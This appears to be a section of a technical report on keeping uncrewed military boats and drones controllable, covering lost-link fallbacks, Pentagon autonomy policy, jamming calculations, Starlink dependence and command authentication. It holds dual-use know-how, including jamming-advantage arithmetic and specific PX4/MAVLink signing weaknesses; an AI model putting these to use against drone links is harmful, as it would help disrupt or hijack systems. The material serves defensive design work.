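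An operator's approval becomes less reliable with time, even if the target stays put. Suppose each minute brings a 0.5 percent chance of some change that would make the operator cancel. The chance of such a change is about 9.5 percent over a 20-minute flight (1 − 0.995^20), but about 1 percent over the last two minutes. The designers could let the drone finish if it loses contact within two minutes of the target, and make it break off if contact is lost earlier.

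Fallbacks can also run in sequence. When its six hours run out, a boat might continue to a meeting point, loiter there for an hour and then go home. If the waiting times and routes vary from boat to boat, an enemy will find it harder to plan around them.

### Authorising the fallback in advance

A fallback is an order given in advance, so only someone who could give the same order over a working link should authorise it. A watch officer who may not approve an attack while in contact with a drone should not be able to choose a setting that lets it attack after contact is lost. Otherwise an enemy could expand what the drone is allowed to do by jamming its link. The authorisation should also expire when the mission ends, so that its settings do not carry over to a later patrol off a different coast.

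Armies have long prepared officers for lost communications by giving them the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for and how it should end. Officers who lose contact can then change the plan and still serve its purpose. Matthew Corbett applies the idea to uncrewed systems with degraded communications in "Commander's Intent for Machines", an essay in a collection from West Point's Modern War Institute.

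It is hard to apply to a boat because it relies on a human officer to fill in what the commander left unsaid. A lieutenant with orders to watch a strait without provoking anyone knows not to chase a ship into a foreign harbour. For the hypothetical boats, somebody has to write that out: the purpose (know where the listed ships are), the limits of time and area, the permitted actions, and an order of priority for when these conflict. The priorities might be to avoid collisions, then to stay out of foreign waters, then to avoid capture, and only then to keep following the ship. With those instructions, a boat can break off a chase at the border without asking. The instructions will still not cover a case their writers did not foresee, such as a listed ship that is sinking with its crew in the water. A more capable onboard model might interpret a looser instruction sensibly, but the commander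 would then have to trust the interpretation as well.

In another essay in the Modern War Institute collection, Jules Hurst argues that algorithms that identify objects should run unsupervised only if the probable harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk through control measures. A spam filter easily meets this standard. A naval mine that distinguishes warships from civilian vessels is far harder to justify, because many nations would want an exceedingly small error rate, and error rates are hard to predict even after extensive testing. On the patrol, a boat that follows the wrong ship for 40 minutes wastes some fuel, but the same recognition error could lead an armed drone to sink a fishing boat. A model that is good enough for one fallback may therefore be unacceptable for another.

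### Autonomy against recall

Designers have to choose what the machine does when it receives no messages. Under a consent rule, it continues only while messages from the operator keep arriving, so jamming stops it. Under a recall rule, it continues unless the operator tells it to stop, so jamming prevents the operator from stopping it. No design can avoid both results while the link is completely dead.

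The argument for carrying on without a link is that a capable enemy will jam constantly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) identifies operating with degraded or denied communications as the expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons. War on the Rocks calls such weapons increasingly critical as the US military prepares for a possible Indo-Pacific war without reliable communications. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of every 100 missions. Under the consent rule, only 40 go ahead, so jamming alone stops the other 60. Under the recall rule, all 100 go ahead. If operators would have called off one mission in twenty, three of the 60 cut-off missions continue when they should not. That is worth accepting for missions that take photographs, but for attacks it depends on what those three hit.

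War on the Rocks also argues that talk of a human "loop" implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, and that the emphasis should be on human judgment in authorising force before deployment. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it lands within a minute or two on a spot that a person chose. A drone that searches for an hour may meet people and vehicles that were somewhere else when the commander authorised it. The comparison therefore supports autonomy over short intervals and against known objects much more than it supports long searches.

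The case for the link is that an operator can use it to see mistakes and take over to correct them. Hurst points out that a human driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, while an algorithm may lack the context to detect that anything has gone wrong. He also warns that models recognise things reliably only in conditions like those of their training, and cites one that identified vehicles easily on the road but made startling errors when they were overturned. His claim that algorithms cannot generalise is too strong for today's largest models, but it still fits the small recognition models that boats and drones carry. Without a link, safety depends on the model, the stored maps and the target list, and an enemy who gains nothing from jamming has more reason to corrupt them.

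Losing the link can also make it unclear whether a weapon was autonomous or under human control. Just Security recounts such a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone. According to a 2021 report for the UN Security Council, Libyan government forces may have used the drone without a data connection to an operator to attack convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs the strike missions.

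Designers can reduce the conflict between the two rules but not remove it. A recall order needs only a few dozen bits, so it can get through jamming that would stop live video. Designers can also apply different rules to different functions. An armed drone that loses contact could keep navigating and taking pictures under a recall rule, but fire only under a consent rule.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

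The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons used to contain an explicit rule on lost communications. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) applied the rule to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a missile on a drone whose operator picks the targets. Designers had to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The rule still allowed a drone to finish an approved attack after the link dropped.

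The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced that version, has no such sentence. Its nearest equivalent requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. If it has also lost its link, it cannot get that input and must end the engagement. Losing contact does not by itself trigger this rule, so an autonomous weapon that is out of contact but still within its approved time and area may continue.

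The deletion has a limited effect because a semi-autonomous weapon, by definition, still engages only what an operator has selected. The 2023 text adds that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a selected group. A drone designed to choose its own targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would generally need senior review under either version. But the Pentagon did give up a plain design requirement that a tester could check by cutting the link. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, did not mention this change when he annotated the new text's most significant changes in *Noteworthy*.

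Another change, which he did pick out, bears on lost links. In 2012, operator-supervised weapons could skip senior review if they defended a base or vessel with people on it, and those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons located elsewhere on a network and weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, provided they target equipment and not people. If the navy put a gun on one of the patrol's boats to shoot down incoming drones, the gun would not need senior review as long as an operator could step in. The operator could step in only while the link worked. Apart from the general limits on time and area, the directive has no rule for what the gun should do once the link fails.

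Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before fielding. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review, and rewriting its fallback could well count as such a change. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Scharre notes that any one reviewing official can now request a waiver, whereas the old wording required them to ask together. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver to it.

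None of this makes a live link compulsory. The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can make those decisions before launch.

The directive's wording may already have changed, because President Trump ordered a rewrite in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days for the rewrite and required a review every year after that, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon issued the update by the September 3 deadline, so designers should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 one.

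The memorandum does not specify what a system should do when it loses a link. It calls for faster deployment but also for "controllable" AI, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is out of contact. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego credited the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons stay within a set area and allow for termination, and feared that a hurried update would weaken such safeguards.

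The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on June 10, would put some of them into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to have methods for intervention or termination and a fail-safe that enables manual control. That could be read strictly, as forbidding a weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its link, or more loosely, as allowing one that can be switched off only while the link works. For semi-autonomous weapons, at least, restoring the 2012 sentence on lost communications would remove the doubt.

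## Keeping links working under jamming, overload and outage

A fallback lets a system work without its link for a limited time, and the link has to come back before that time runs out. The best-known threat to links is jamming, which is transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot pick out the wanted signal. Links also fail when a force sends more data than they can carry, or when the company that runs them stops providing the service. The US Navy and Ukraine have both had such failures since 2025.

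### How a jammer wins

A jammed receiver picks up the signal it wants and the jammer's signal together, and it can read the first only if the second is not too strong. Engineers compare them with the jamming-to-signal ratio, J/S. In open space both signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel, so

J/S = (Pⱼ × Gⱼ × Rₜ²) / (Pₜ × Gₜ × Rⱼ²)

where P is transmitted power, G is antenna gain (how strongly an antenna concentrates its energy towards the receiver) and R is the distance to the receiver. The small j stands for the jammer and the small t for the friendly transmitter. *Objective 3.10*, a lesson from an engineering course, derives the same formula the other way up, as signal over noise. The frequency and the receiver's own antenna gain cancel out, because they affect both signals alike.

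Suppose a drone is 10 km from a controller transmitting 1 watt and 5 km from a 10-watt jammer. The jammer has ten times the power and is half as far away, which multiplies its received strength by another four, so its signal arrives 40 times stronger than the controller's. On the decibel scale, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio, that is 16 dB. Suppose also that the drone's receiver needs the wanted signal to be four times stronger than the jamming, a margin of 6 dB. The link then has to recover 22 dB, or a factor of about 160.

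The calculation assumes free space, with no ground or buildings in the way. It also assumes that the controller's and jammer's antennas have the same gain, that the drone receives equally well from both directions, and that all the jammer's power falls inside the channel the drone is using.

The free-space model is a fair approximation for a drone well above the ground, but a poor one between two boats or two trucks, where the reflection off the surface partly cancels the direct signal and strength falls with the fourth power of distance. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in an electronic-warfare trade journal, uses this "two-ray" formula for antennas less than about five metres high and more than about a kilometre apart. With the same powers and distances, the formula gives the jammer a 22 dB advantage, and the link would have to recover 28 dB.

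A modest change in a jammer's distance can decide whether it cuts a link. *Objective 3.10* gives the example of an aircraft with a 2-kilowatt jammer trying to cut off a missile site that gets its information from a 1-kilowatt radio 80 km away. The site needs the radio's signal to be at least 6 percent as strong as the jamming. When the aircraft is 75 km from the site, the signal is 6.6 percent as strong and the link holds. At 50 km, the figure falls to 2.9 percent and the site loses contact. The jamming starts to work at about 72 km.

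An attacking drone usually flies towards the jammer and away from its controller, so the jamming signal it receives gets stronger while the control signal gets weaker. If the jammer in the first example stands beside the target, 15 km from the controller, its advantage grows from 16 dB when the drone is 10 km from the controller to 33 dB when the drone is 1 km from the target. The radio link is therefore hardest to protect in the last stretch of the flight.

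The same geometry helps an operator who can get close to the other end of the link. JED uses "parity distance" for the range at which the wanted signal equals the jamming, and "burn through" for the signal overcoming the jamming at shorter range. In the drone example, the parity distance is 1.6 km, and the controller would have to come within 800 metres of the drone to have the full 6 dB margin. JED also warns that the jamming side may report a link as cut when the two ends have moved close enough together to burn through.

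Jamming also acts on receivers, so it can affect the two ends of a link differently. A jammer near a drone may block the commands sent to it, leaving the operator without control but still receiving clear video, because the operator is much farther from the jammer.

### Recovering the 22 decibels

To overcome the jamming with power alone, the controller would have to transmit about 160 watts instead of one. It would need heavier batteries, and any direction finder could locate its signal. Most anti-jam methods instead make better use of the power already available.

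Spread spectrum sends a signal across a much wider band than the data needs. In the direct-sequence version, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking code. The receiver applies the same code, which gathers the wanted signal and leaves the jamming spread out. The benefit is roughly the ratio between the two bandwidths, so recovering 22 dB takes about 160 times the normal bandwidth. Commands at 10 kilobits a second would need around 1.6 megahertz, which is easy to find. Video at 2 megabits a second would need around 320 megahertz, but the whole band used by SINCGARS, the US military's main combat radio, is only 58 megahertz wide.

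The main drawback of spreading signals is therefore the bandwidth it uses. GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026) reports that spectrum is limited, demand for it is growing, and users on the same frequency can disrupt one another. Twenty boats that each spread their signals widely will interfere with one another unless somebody coordinates their codes and channels.

Lowering a link's data rate makes it harder to jam, just as widening its band does. A link built for 2 megabits a second could drop video and send about 12,600 bits a second in the same bandwidth, with 22 dB more resistance to jamming. A 50-bit recall order would still take only four milliseconds to send. Designers should therefore let a link cut back to its most important messages rather than fail altogether.

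Frequency hopping moves a narrow signal from channel to channel in a secret order shared by the sender and receiver. SINCGARS changes frequency more than 100 times a second, according to *Objective 3.10*, and Bluetooth does so 1,600 times a second over 79 frequencies. A jammer that cannot follow the hops must either divide its power among all the channels or block a few and disrupt only the hops that land on them. Error-correcting codes can repair the occasional lost hop.

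A hopping radio can move on before a jammer finds it, as the lesson describes, but this depends on the jammer. JED describes "reactive" jammers, which listen and transmit the moment they detect a signal, and "cognitive" ones, which use machine learning to do this better. At 100 hops a second, the radio stays on each frequency for ten milliseconds, and a jammer that finds it within one millisecond can spoil nine-tenths of the transmission. At 1,600 hops a second, the radio would change frequency before a jammer that takes one millisecond could find it.

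Both methods need a shared secret code and, like the patrol's mesh radios, closely matched clocks. An enemy who captures a radio with its code loaded can follow the hops. Neither method proves who sent a message; the cryptography described in the next section does that.

A directional antenna can make the drone more sensitive to signals from the controller's direction than from the jammer's. If the antenna favours signals from behind, where the controller is, by 12 dB over signals from ahead, the jammer's advantage drops from 16 dB to 4 dB. That leaves only 10 dB to recover, which spreading the signal by a factor of ten would provide. JED credits most improvement in both communications and jamming to better antennas.

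A directional antenna has to keep pointing the right way while a drone banks or a boat rolls, and it helps little when the jammer lies in the same direction as the controller. Arrays of several small antennas can do better by electronically cancelling signals from a jammer's direction. They cost more and need more computing, and an array of n antennas can cancel at most n − 1 jammers, a limit that an enemy with many cheap jammers can exceed.

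### Relays and mesh networks

A relay shortens the distance the wanted signal has to travel. If one is placed halfway between the controller and the drone in the example, with the jammer farther along the same line, the jammer's advantage at the drone falls from 16 dB to 10 dB. At the relay, 10 km from the jammer, the advantage is 4 dB, so both hops are easier than the original link.

A mesh can route messages around a craft that an enemy has jammed or sunk, but relaying reduces capacity. If all the craft share a channel, a relay can't send and receive at once, so a two-hop route carries about half as much data as a direct link and a three-hop route about a third. Each relay also adds delay and gives the enemy another transmitter to find. In the hypothetical patrol, a boat relaying between two halves of the group may use up its fuel holding position instead of searching.

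Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* reports that Ukrainian jamming was effective enough to force Russian developers to change their designs, and many Russian drones now use jam-resistant mesh radios or optical fibre. The mesh modems are off-the-shelf Chinese products, which makes them easy to buy in quantity but leaves Russia dependent on a supplier it does not control.

### Optical fibre and the evidence from Ukraine

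Radio jammers cannot interfere with the control link to a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, however close the drone gets to the jammer. The lack of a radio signal also makes these drones harder to detect, according to Forces News, a British military news service.

The cable has its own problems. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) puts the typical range in most units at 15 to 25 km, though some teams were working towards 50. The spool weighs more than a kilogram and changes the drone's balance. Because the fibre has no protective sheath, a single kink or uneven winding at the factory can ruin it, and a brief power cut there can spoil a batch. One crew made several supply runs under fire, then found that the drones were defective. A member of the Ukrainian armed forces told United24 Media that wires strung in a drone's path can snap the fibre, although he had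 not seen this work himself. Fibre would suit the hypothetical patrol poorly, because six drones criss-crossing a busy strait would soon tangle their cables with ships and each other.

It is hard to estimate how many drones fibre saves, because there seems to be no reliable public count of drones lost to jamming. Such losses are difficult to count because when the screen goes blank, the pilot often can't tell whether the cause was a jammer, a bullet or a loose connector. Steckler cites a 10–20 percent success rate for drones without AI-assisted navigation. The other 80–90 percent is only an upper limit on losses to jamming, since it includes every kind of failure.

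The spread of fibre-optic drones is better indirect evidence, because crews would hardly accept a shorter range and a heavy spool if jamming were a minor nuisance. But the figures on their use were compiled in very different ways. In January 2026 Serhii Melnyk, who heads an analysis section at a Ukrainian military centre, gave Ukrainska Pravda an estimate of at most 15 percent of all drones along the front, though the share varied greatly from unit to unit. By September, fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one force, so the two figures do not show that the share along the whole front rose from 15 to 70 percent in eight months.

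Delivery records also show growth. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total* (2026) gives the Defence Ministry's count of 374,000 fibre-optic drones received through its procurement agency in 2025, and over 92 percent as many in less than four months of 2026. That is at least 86,000 a month, up from an average of 31,000 in 2025. The growth since late 2025 was probably less steep, because a former defence minister counted 352,000 deliveries from July 2025 on. These records cover supply, including drones that turned out to be defective, but leave out drones that volunteers bought.

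Evidence of how widely Russia uses fibre-controlled drones is mostly impressions. A spokeswoman for Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told United24 Media that half or slightly less of the drones used against her unit were fibre-controlled, but said it was difficult to give an exact figure. A Ukrainian pilot told Ukrainska Pravda it felt as if the Russians had switched to fibre almost completely. In November, Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser on defence technology, said that Russia had stepped up its use of fibre-controlled Molniya drones in several areas, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

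The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, studied strike videos that Russian war bloggers posted between August 2024 and September 2025. A disproportionate share of the attacks by fibre-optic drones took place around Kursk, where the think tank believes they helped to make Ukraine's position unsustainable. Because the bloggers post successful strikes, the videos are a reasonable guide to where Russia used these drones, but they don't show how often the drones failed.

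### Satellites and the Navy's tests

Fibre cannot reach a boat hundreds of kilometres away, and a mesh needs a chain of craft to reach it. A satellite can reach it in one hop. Jamming can still disrupt the link, since a satellite 550 km overhead is at a 41 dB disadvantage from distance alone against a jammer 5 km from the terminal. Narrow beams make up much of that, because a terminal pointed at the sky picks up little from a jammer on the horizon. SpaceX's Starlink internet service has close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit, so it can also lose some of them and keep working.

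Overload, rather than jamming, caused the US Navy's trouble with Starlink during tests of uncrewed boats together with flying drones in California in April 2025. Controlling several of them at once took so much data that Starlink struggled to hold a solid connection. Jeans (2026) reported this in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX*, drawing on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the tests. The Navy concluded in its safety report that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also found fault with radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

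Overload like this is easy to miss in a small trial. Suppose each of the hypothetical patrol's 26 craft produces 4 megabits of video a second and the satellite service can carry 60 megabits a second from that area. Fifteen craft fit exactly, so testing the boats one at a time would reveal no queue. With all 26 transmitting, demand is 104 megabits a second, and after one minute a boat's report of an engine fire would wait behind 44 seconds of unsent data. Sending urgent messages first solves that problem with almost no drawback, and lower-resolution video reduces the overload.

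More connection problems followed in another series of tests that summer, and their cause is unclear from the documents. Then in August 2025 a global Starlink outage cut off millions of users. It halted the Navy's operations for almost an hour and left two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing off the California coast. Navy officials realised that they had found a single point of failure. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told Reuters that the department relies on "multiple, robust, resilient systems". The boats evidently had no adequate substitute for Starlink that day, though her statement may well be true of the department as a whole.

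Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks Starlink is still worth the risk. It is cheap and already on sale, and he argues that users should accept its vulnerabilities in exchange for "the ubiquity it provides". His case is strong for ordinary outages, because an hour without service in a year means availability of about 99.99 percent, which would be hard to match with many purpose-built military links. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds that without Starlink the US government would have no access to a global network of low-orbit communications satellites.

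But a yearly average doesn't show that all two dozen boats stopped at once. If each boat had lost its link for an hour on a different day, the Navy would hardly have noticed. Clark's argument is also about accidents, so it doesn't help a buyer much with a supplier that changes the terms of service during a war.

### Depending on one supplier

On the night of October 14, 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their connections to Starshield, the military-grade version of Starlink, when they flew too fast. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) gives thresholds from 72 to 161 km/h for different units and craft. Within about a day the limit settled at 160 km/h, which was still too low for an interceptor chasing a jet-powered drone.

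The likely cause was an existing safeguard. Kirill Lyukov, who runs the drone department of a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, told Militarnyi that ordinary terminals had been dropping out above 70 km/h since SpaceX moved to stop Russian forces from using Starlink. Ukrainian military accounts were exempt. If somebody changes that exemption, or a software fault removes it, the terminal still works on a bench or in a parked truck and fails only in flight.

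Service returned to normal ten days later. Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted*, reported stable connections at more than 400 km/h. Zoria (2026), in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*, reported that the cap was back by November 12. It was still in force on November 27, when a senior member of the Ukrainian military said it applied only over Russian-occupied land, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Another military source said some strike missions had suffered extremely high losses and others had been cancelled.

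Nobody has accepted responsibility for the restrictions. Reuters, as summarised in h.ua's *Білий дім наказав Пентагону обмежити Starshield для ЗСУ* (2026), cited two American officials and one Western official in tracing the October order to the White House. A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that Washington had given no orders and that the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the government decides. In November, by President Volodymyr Zelensky's account in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), SpaceX denied that there were any restrictions and blamed a technical issue. Ukraine therefore depends on a link that Germany reportedly pays for,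 SpaceX operates and the US government may control.

The measured effect on air defence was smaller than feared. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 percent during the October cap, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine's jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). Ten days is a short period, and other causes could explain the drop. If the cap was the cause, it let about 13 percent more drones through. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, and at that rate nearly 200 more would get through in a month. The average also does not account for the resources used as substitutes, including F-16 flights and scarce missiles.

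Zelensky blames the November cap for successful attacks on electrical substations. A cap that applies only over occupied territory would not easily explain those attacks, unless the interceptors were meeting the drones there or the boundaries changed during the month. The losses among strike drones fit the reported boundaries better, but the evidence for those losses comes from anonymous officers who have reason to want the cap lifted.

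The American military depends on SpaceX for more than Starlink. Jeans describes the company as having a near-monopoly on space launches, and in March 2026 the Space Force moved a GPS satellite to a SpaceX rocket for the fourth time. A boat that gets its orders through Starlink and its position from GPS therefore relies partly on SpaceX for both in the long run. Amazon's agreement to buy the satellite maker Globalstar for $11.6 billion may eventually produce a real competitor. Until then, a buyer can at least write terms on speed, area and notice of changes into the contract, and test the terminals at the speeds the craft will reach.

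### Several links together

The usual protection against losing a link is to have another one. Availability, the share of time a link works, gives a rough estimate of the benefit. A link with 99.9 percent availability is down for 0.001 of the year, or 8.8 hours. If a second link has the same availability and fails independently, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds.

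If a tenth of each link's failures have a cause that disables both links, these shared failures alone take up 0.0001 of the year. Both links are then down together for about 53 minutes a year in total, a hundred times as long as if their failures were independent.

| Links at 99.9% availability | Time per year with no link |
|---|---|
| One | 8.8 hours |
| Two, independent failures | 32 seconds |
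| Two, a tenth of failures shared | 53 minutes |
| Three, a tenth of failures shared by all | 53 minutes |
| Two, a hundredth of failures shared | 6 minutes |

Adding a third link makes no visible difference while the shared cause remains. Removing most of the shared failures cuts the lost time by nearly 90%, often for less money than another radio. A shared cause can be as ordinary as a single power supply, mast or software update. In the hypothetical patrol, shared causes include GPS time, which synchronizes the mesh radios. The Navy's April 2025 tests are also a useful caution, because the safety report found problems with equipment from three suppliers.

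The 53 minutes are a fair forecast of breakdowns but not of outages in combat, because multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the links fail independently. An enemy who jams the patrol's satellite service has every reason to jam its mesh at the same time. The enemy also chooses when to attack. Random failures would mostly happen when the patrol is not under attack, and the chance of having no link at a given moment would be one in 10,000. During an attack by an enemy who has prepared for both links, that chance could be close to 100%.

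Against an enemy, a set of links is better judged by how many different things he would have to do at once to cut them all. One jammer may be enough to block two radios in the same band. Blocking a satellite terminal and a short-range mesh in another band takes two jammers in different places, and a slow long-range radio as a third link would require another. Each added link adds weight, uses power, requires training and puts one more set of keys aboard a boat that the enemy might capture. Trials under live jamming, such as those in Alaska described in the section on testing, are a much better way to find out whether a combination works than multiplying percentages.

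The backup must also be able to handle the traffic moved onto it. If the patrol's satellite service fails and 104 megabits a second of video suddenly moves to a radio that carries one megabit a second, the radio link will overload and fail within moments. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the radio may carry, which will be only recall orders, collision warnings, positions and perhaps a single still picture of a ship that a person needs to see.

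## Proving that commands and positions are genuine

A working link can still carry a forged order. When the hypothetical patrol's backup radio delivers a recall, each boat has to check that the order came from the station, that nobody changed it and that it is not a recording of an earlier one. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages with secret keys, makes these checks reliable as long as the keys stay secret. It protects satellite positions less well, so a boat also has to compare them with readings from its other sensors.

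### Encryption and authentication

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Authentication checks who sent the message and whether it has been changed. With some forms of encryption, an attacker who can't read a message can still change parts of it, and the receiver will decrypt the altered version without detecting the change. Modern systems usually encrypt and authenticate together, but a designer can also leave a message readable and only authenticate it.

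A drone may need authentication more than encryption. Forging orders would let an enemy control the patrol's boats, whereas reading the search order would only reveal where they will be that day. The ability to forge orders also lasts until somebody changes the keys, while stolen information tends to lose its value sooner. Video of a moving ship, for example, is of little use by evening. Secrecy matters more on some missions, such as filming the area around hidden soldiers.

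The American Predator drone is the best-known case of missing encryption. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2009 that militants in Iraq had recorded live Predator video with cheap commercial software, because the aircraft transmitted it unencrypted. US troops found the recordings on captured laptops, but found no evidence that anyone had taken control of an aircraft. According to the Journal, the Pentagon had known of the weakness since the 1990s and assumed that local adversaries would not know how to exploit it. Fixing it was slow, partly because troops on the ground watched the same video on portable receivers, which would all have to be able to decrypt it. Wired reported in 2012 that more than half of the Predator and Reaper fleet still lacked full encryption.

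### One order, from signing to acceptance

Suppose the watch officer wants boat 7 to come home. The station's software writes a short message containing the recipient, the action, a serial number and an expiry time. It then computes a digital signature using the station's private key, a secret number that never leaves the station. The signature depends on every bit of the message, so changing "boat 7" to "boat 8" makes it invalid. The software encrypts the signed order and transmits it.

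Boat 7 decrypts the order and checks the signature with the station's public key, which engineers loaded at the pier. A public key can check signatures but cannot create them. If *n* is the order's serial number, *e* its expiry time and *t* the time now, the boat accepts the order only if the signature is valid and

*n* > *n*(last accepted) and *t* < *e*.

The boat also checks that the order names it as the recipient and that the sender is allowed to give this kind of order. An engineer with permission only to request fault reports, for example, should not be able to send a boat home. The boat then saves the new serial number, turns for home and returns a signed acknowledgement.

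The serial number stops a simple replay. If the enemy records order 41 and transmits it after the boat has accepted order 57, the boat rejects it. But if jamming keeps order 58 from arriving and the enemy transmits a recording of it the next day, only the expiry time shows that the order is old, because the boat has never received number 58.

Checking whether an order has expired requires only a rough clock. A clock that gains 0.1 microseconds every second, the figure used earlier for the patrol, takes 19 years to be wrong by a minute. The check would therefore still work after a loss of satellite time that breaks the radio mesh. False satellite time is more dangerous, because a boat whose clock has been moved a day ahead will reject today's genuine orders as expired. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting how far any one source can move the clock.

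A valid signature proves only that somebody used the station's key. An intruder logged in as the watch officer would also get a valid signature, so the station also needs the kind of access controls discussed under approvals.

### Keys, and what a captured boat gives away

The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for US military and intelligence systems, notes in *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) that more security products fail through errors in implementation or configuration than through flaws in their algorithms. Much of the configuration is key management, which means creating, loading and replacing keys, and cancelling those an enemy may have.

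The simplest arrangement for the hypothetical patrol is for the station and all 26 craft to share one secret key. But anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also create one. If the enemy captures a single boat and extracts the key, it can read all the traffic and forge orders to the other 25 craft. The station can't safely send a replacement key under the old one, because the enemy could read that too. Unless the craft carry a separate key for receiving replacements, the remaining 25 must return to the pier to get a new one.

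If each craft shares a different key with the station, capturing one craft exposes only that craft's key. The enemy can then send false reports in its name but cannot give orders to the others. However, the craft also have to talk to each other, and a separate key for every pair among 27 parties makes 351 keys. A system of digital signatures needs only 27 private keys, one for each party. Each craft carries its own private key and everyone else's public keys, which cannot be used to forge signatures, while the station's private key stays ashore.

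The other craft must still learn that a boat has been captured, and the station may not know either, since a captured boat and a jammed one can both go silent. Even when the station cancels the boat's key, jamming may stop the notice from reaching every craft. Credentials that expire by themselves limit the damage. If they last 24 hours, a captured boat could pass as genuine for up to a day with any craft that missed the notice. If they last one hour, jamming that lasts longer would drop loyal boats out of the mesh. The patrol commander already lets boats search for six hours without contact, so a lifetime somewhat above six hours would be a reasonable start.

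An enemy who captures a boat can also read a month of previously recorded traffic if the boat used one encryption key throughout and still holds it. The boat can prevent this by agreeing on a new key for each session and deleting the old one. Chips that erase their keys when someone opens the case also help, but a capable laboratory may defeat them. In 2000 the National Research Council had no good answer to captured terminals, and these measures mainly reduce what an enemy gains from capturing one.

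### Message signing in MAVLink

Many small drones and their ground stations communicate through MAVLink, an open message format. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* specifies optional signing for the format's second version. Both ends share a 32-byte key, so either can create a valid message, and the method is not a digital signature in the sense above.

The sender adds 13 bytes to each message: one byte identifying the link, a six-byte timestamp and a six-byte signature. The timestamp counts units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015 and must rise with every message on a link. To make the signature, the sender joins the key, the message, the link number and the timestamp, then runs them through SHA-256 and keeps the first 48 bits of the result. SHA-256 is a standard function that reduces any data to a 256-bit fingerprint. A guessed signature has a one in 2^48 (about 280 trillion)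 chance of being correct, so an enemy making a thousand guesses a second would need about 8,900 years on average to succeed.

The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the signatures differ. The timestamp serves as both the serial number and the expiry time, so the receiver also discards a message whose timestamp is older than the last one in the same stream or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

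Most weaknesses in message signing come from how people set it up. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, signing is off by default. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* warns that turning it on has no effect until someone also loads a key, and that the craft accepts all messages until then.

PX4 keeps the key on a removable memory card, where anyone holding the drone can read it. If every drone in a unit has the same key, losing one drone exposes them all. MAVLink's standard software libraries support only one key per link, but MAVLink describes this as the developers' choice, and other software can keep a separate key for each connection.

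Restarts also weaken the protection against replayed messages. PX4 saves the current time when it shuts down properly, but most users pull the battery instead, so the saved time usually dates from when somebody loaded the key. Saving the time at least once a minute, as the MAVLink specification recommends, largely solves the problem.

PX4 also accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status, reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. These may come from equipment that cannot sign them, and ignoring a real collision warning could be fatal. But an enemy could forge unsigned messages, so designers of military drones should limit how far an unsigned warning alone can change a drone's course.

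Versions of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* differ on how a craft gets its first signing key. In one version, the craft accepts keys only over a USB cable. In another, a craft without a key accepts its first one over any link. Loading the key by cable before the first flight is safe in both cases.

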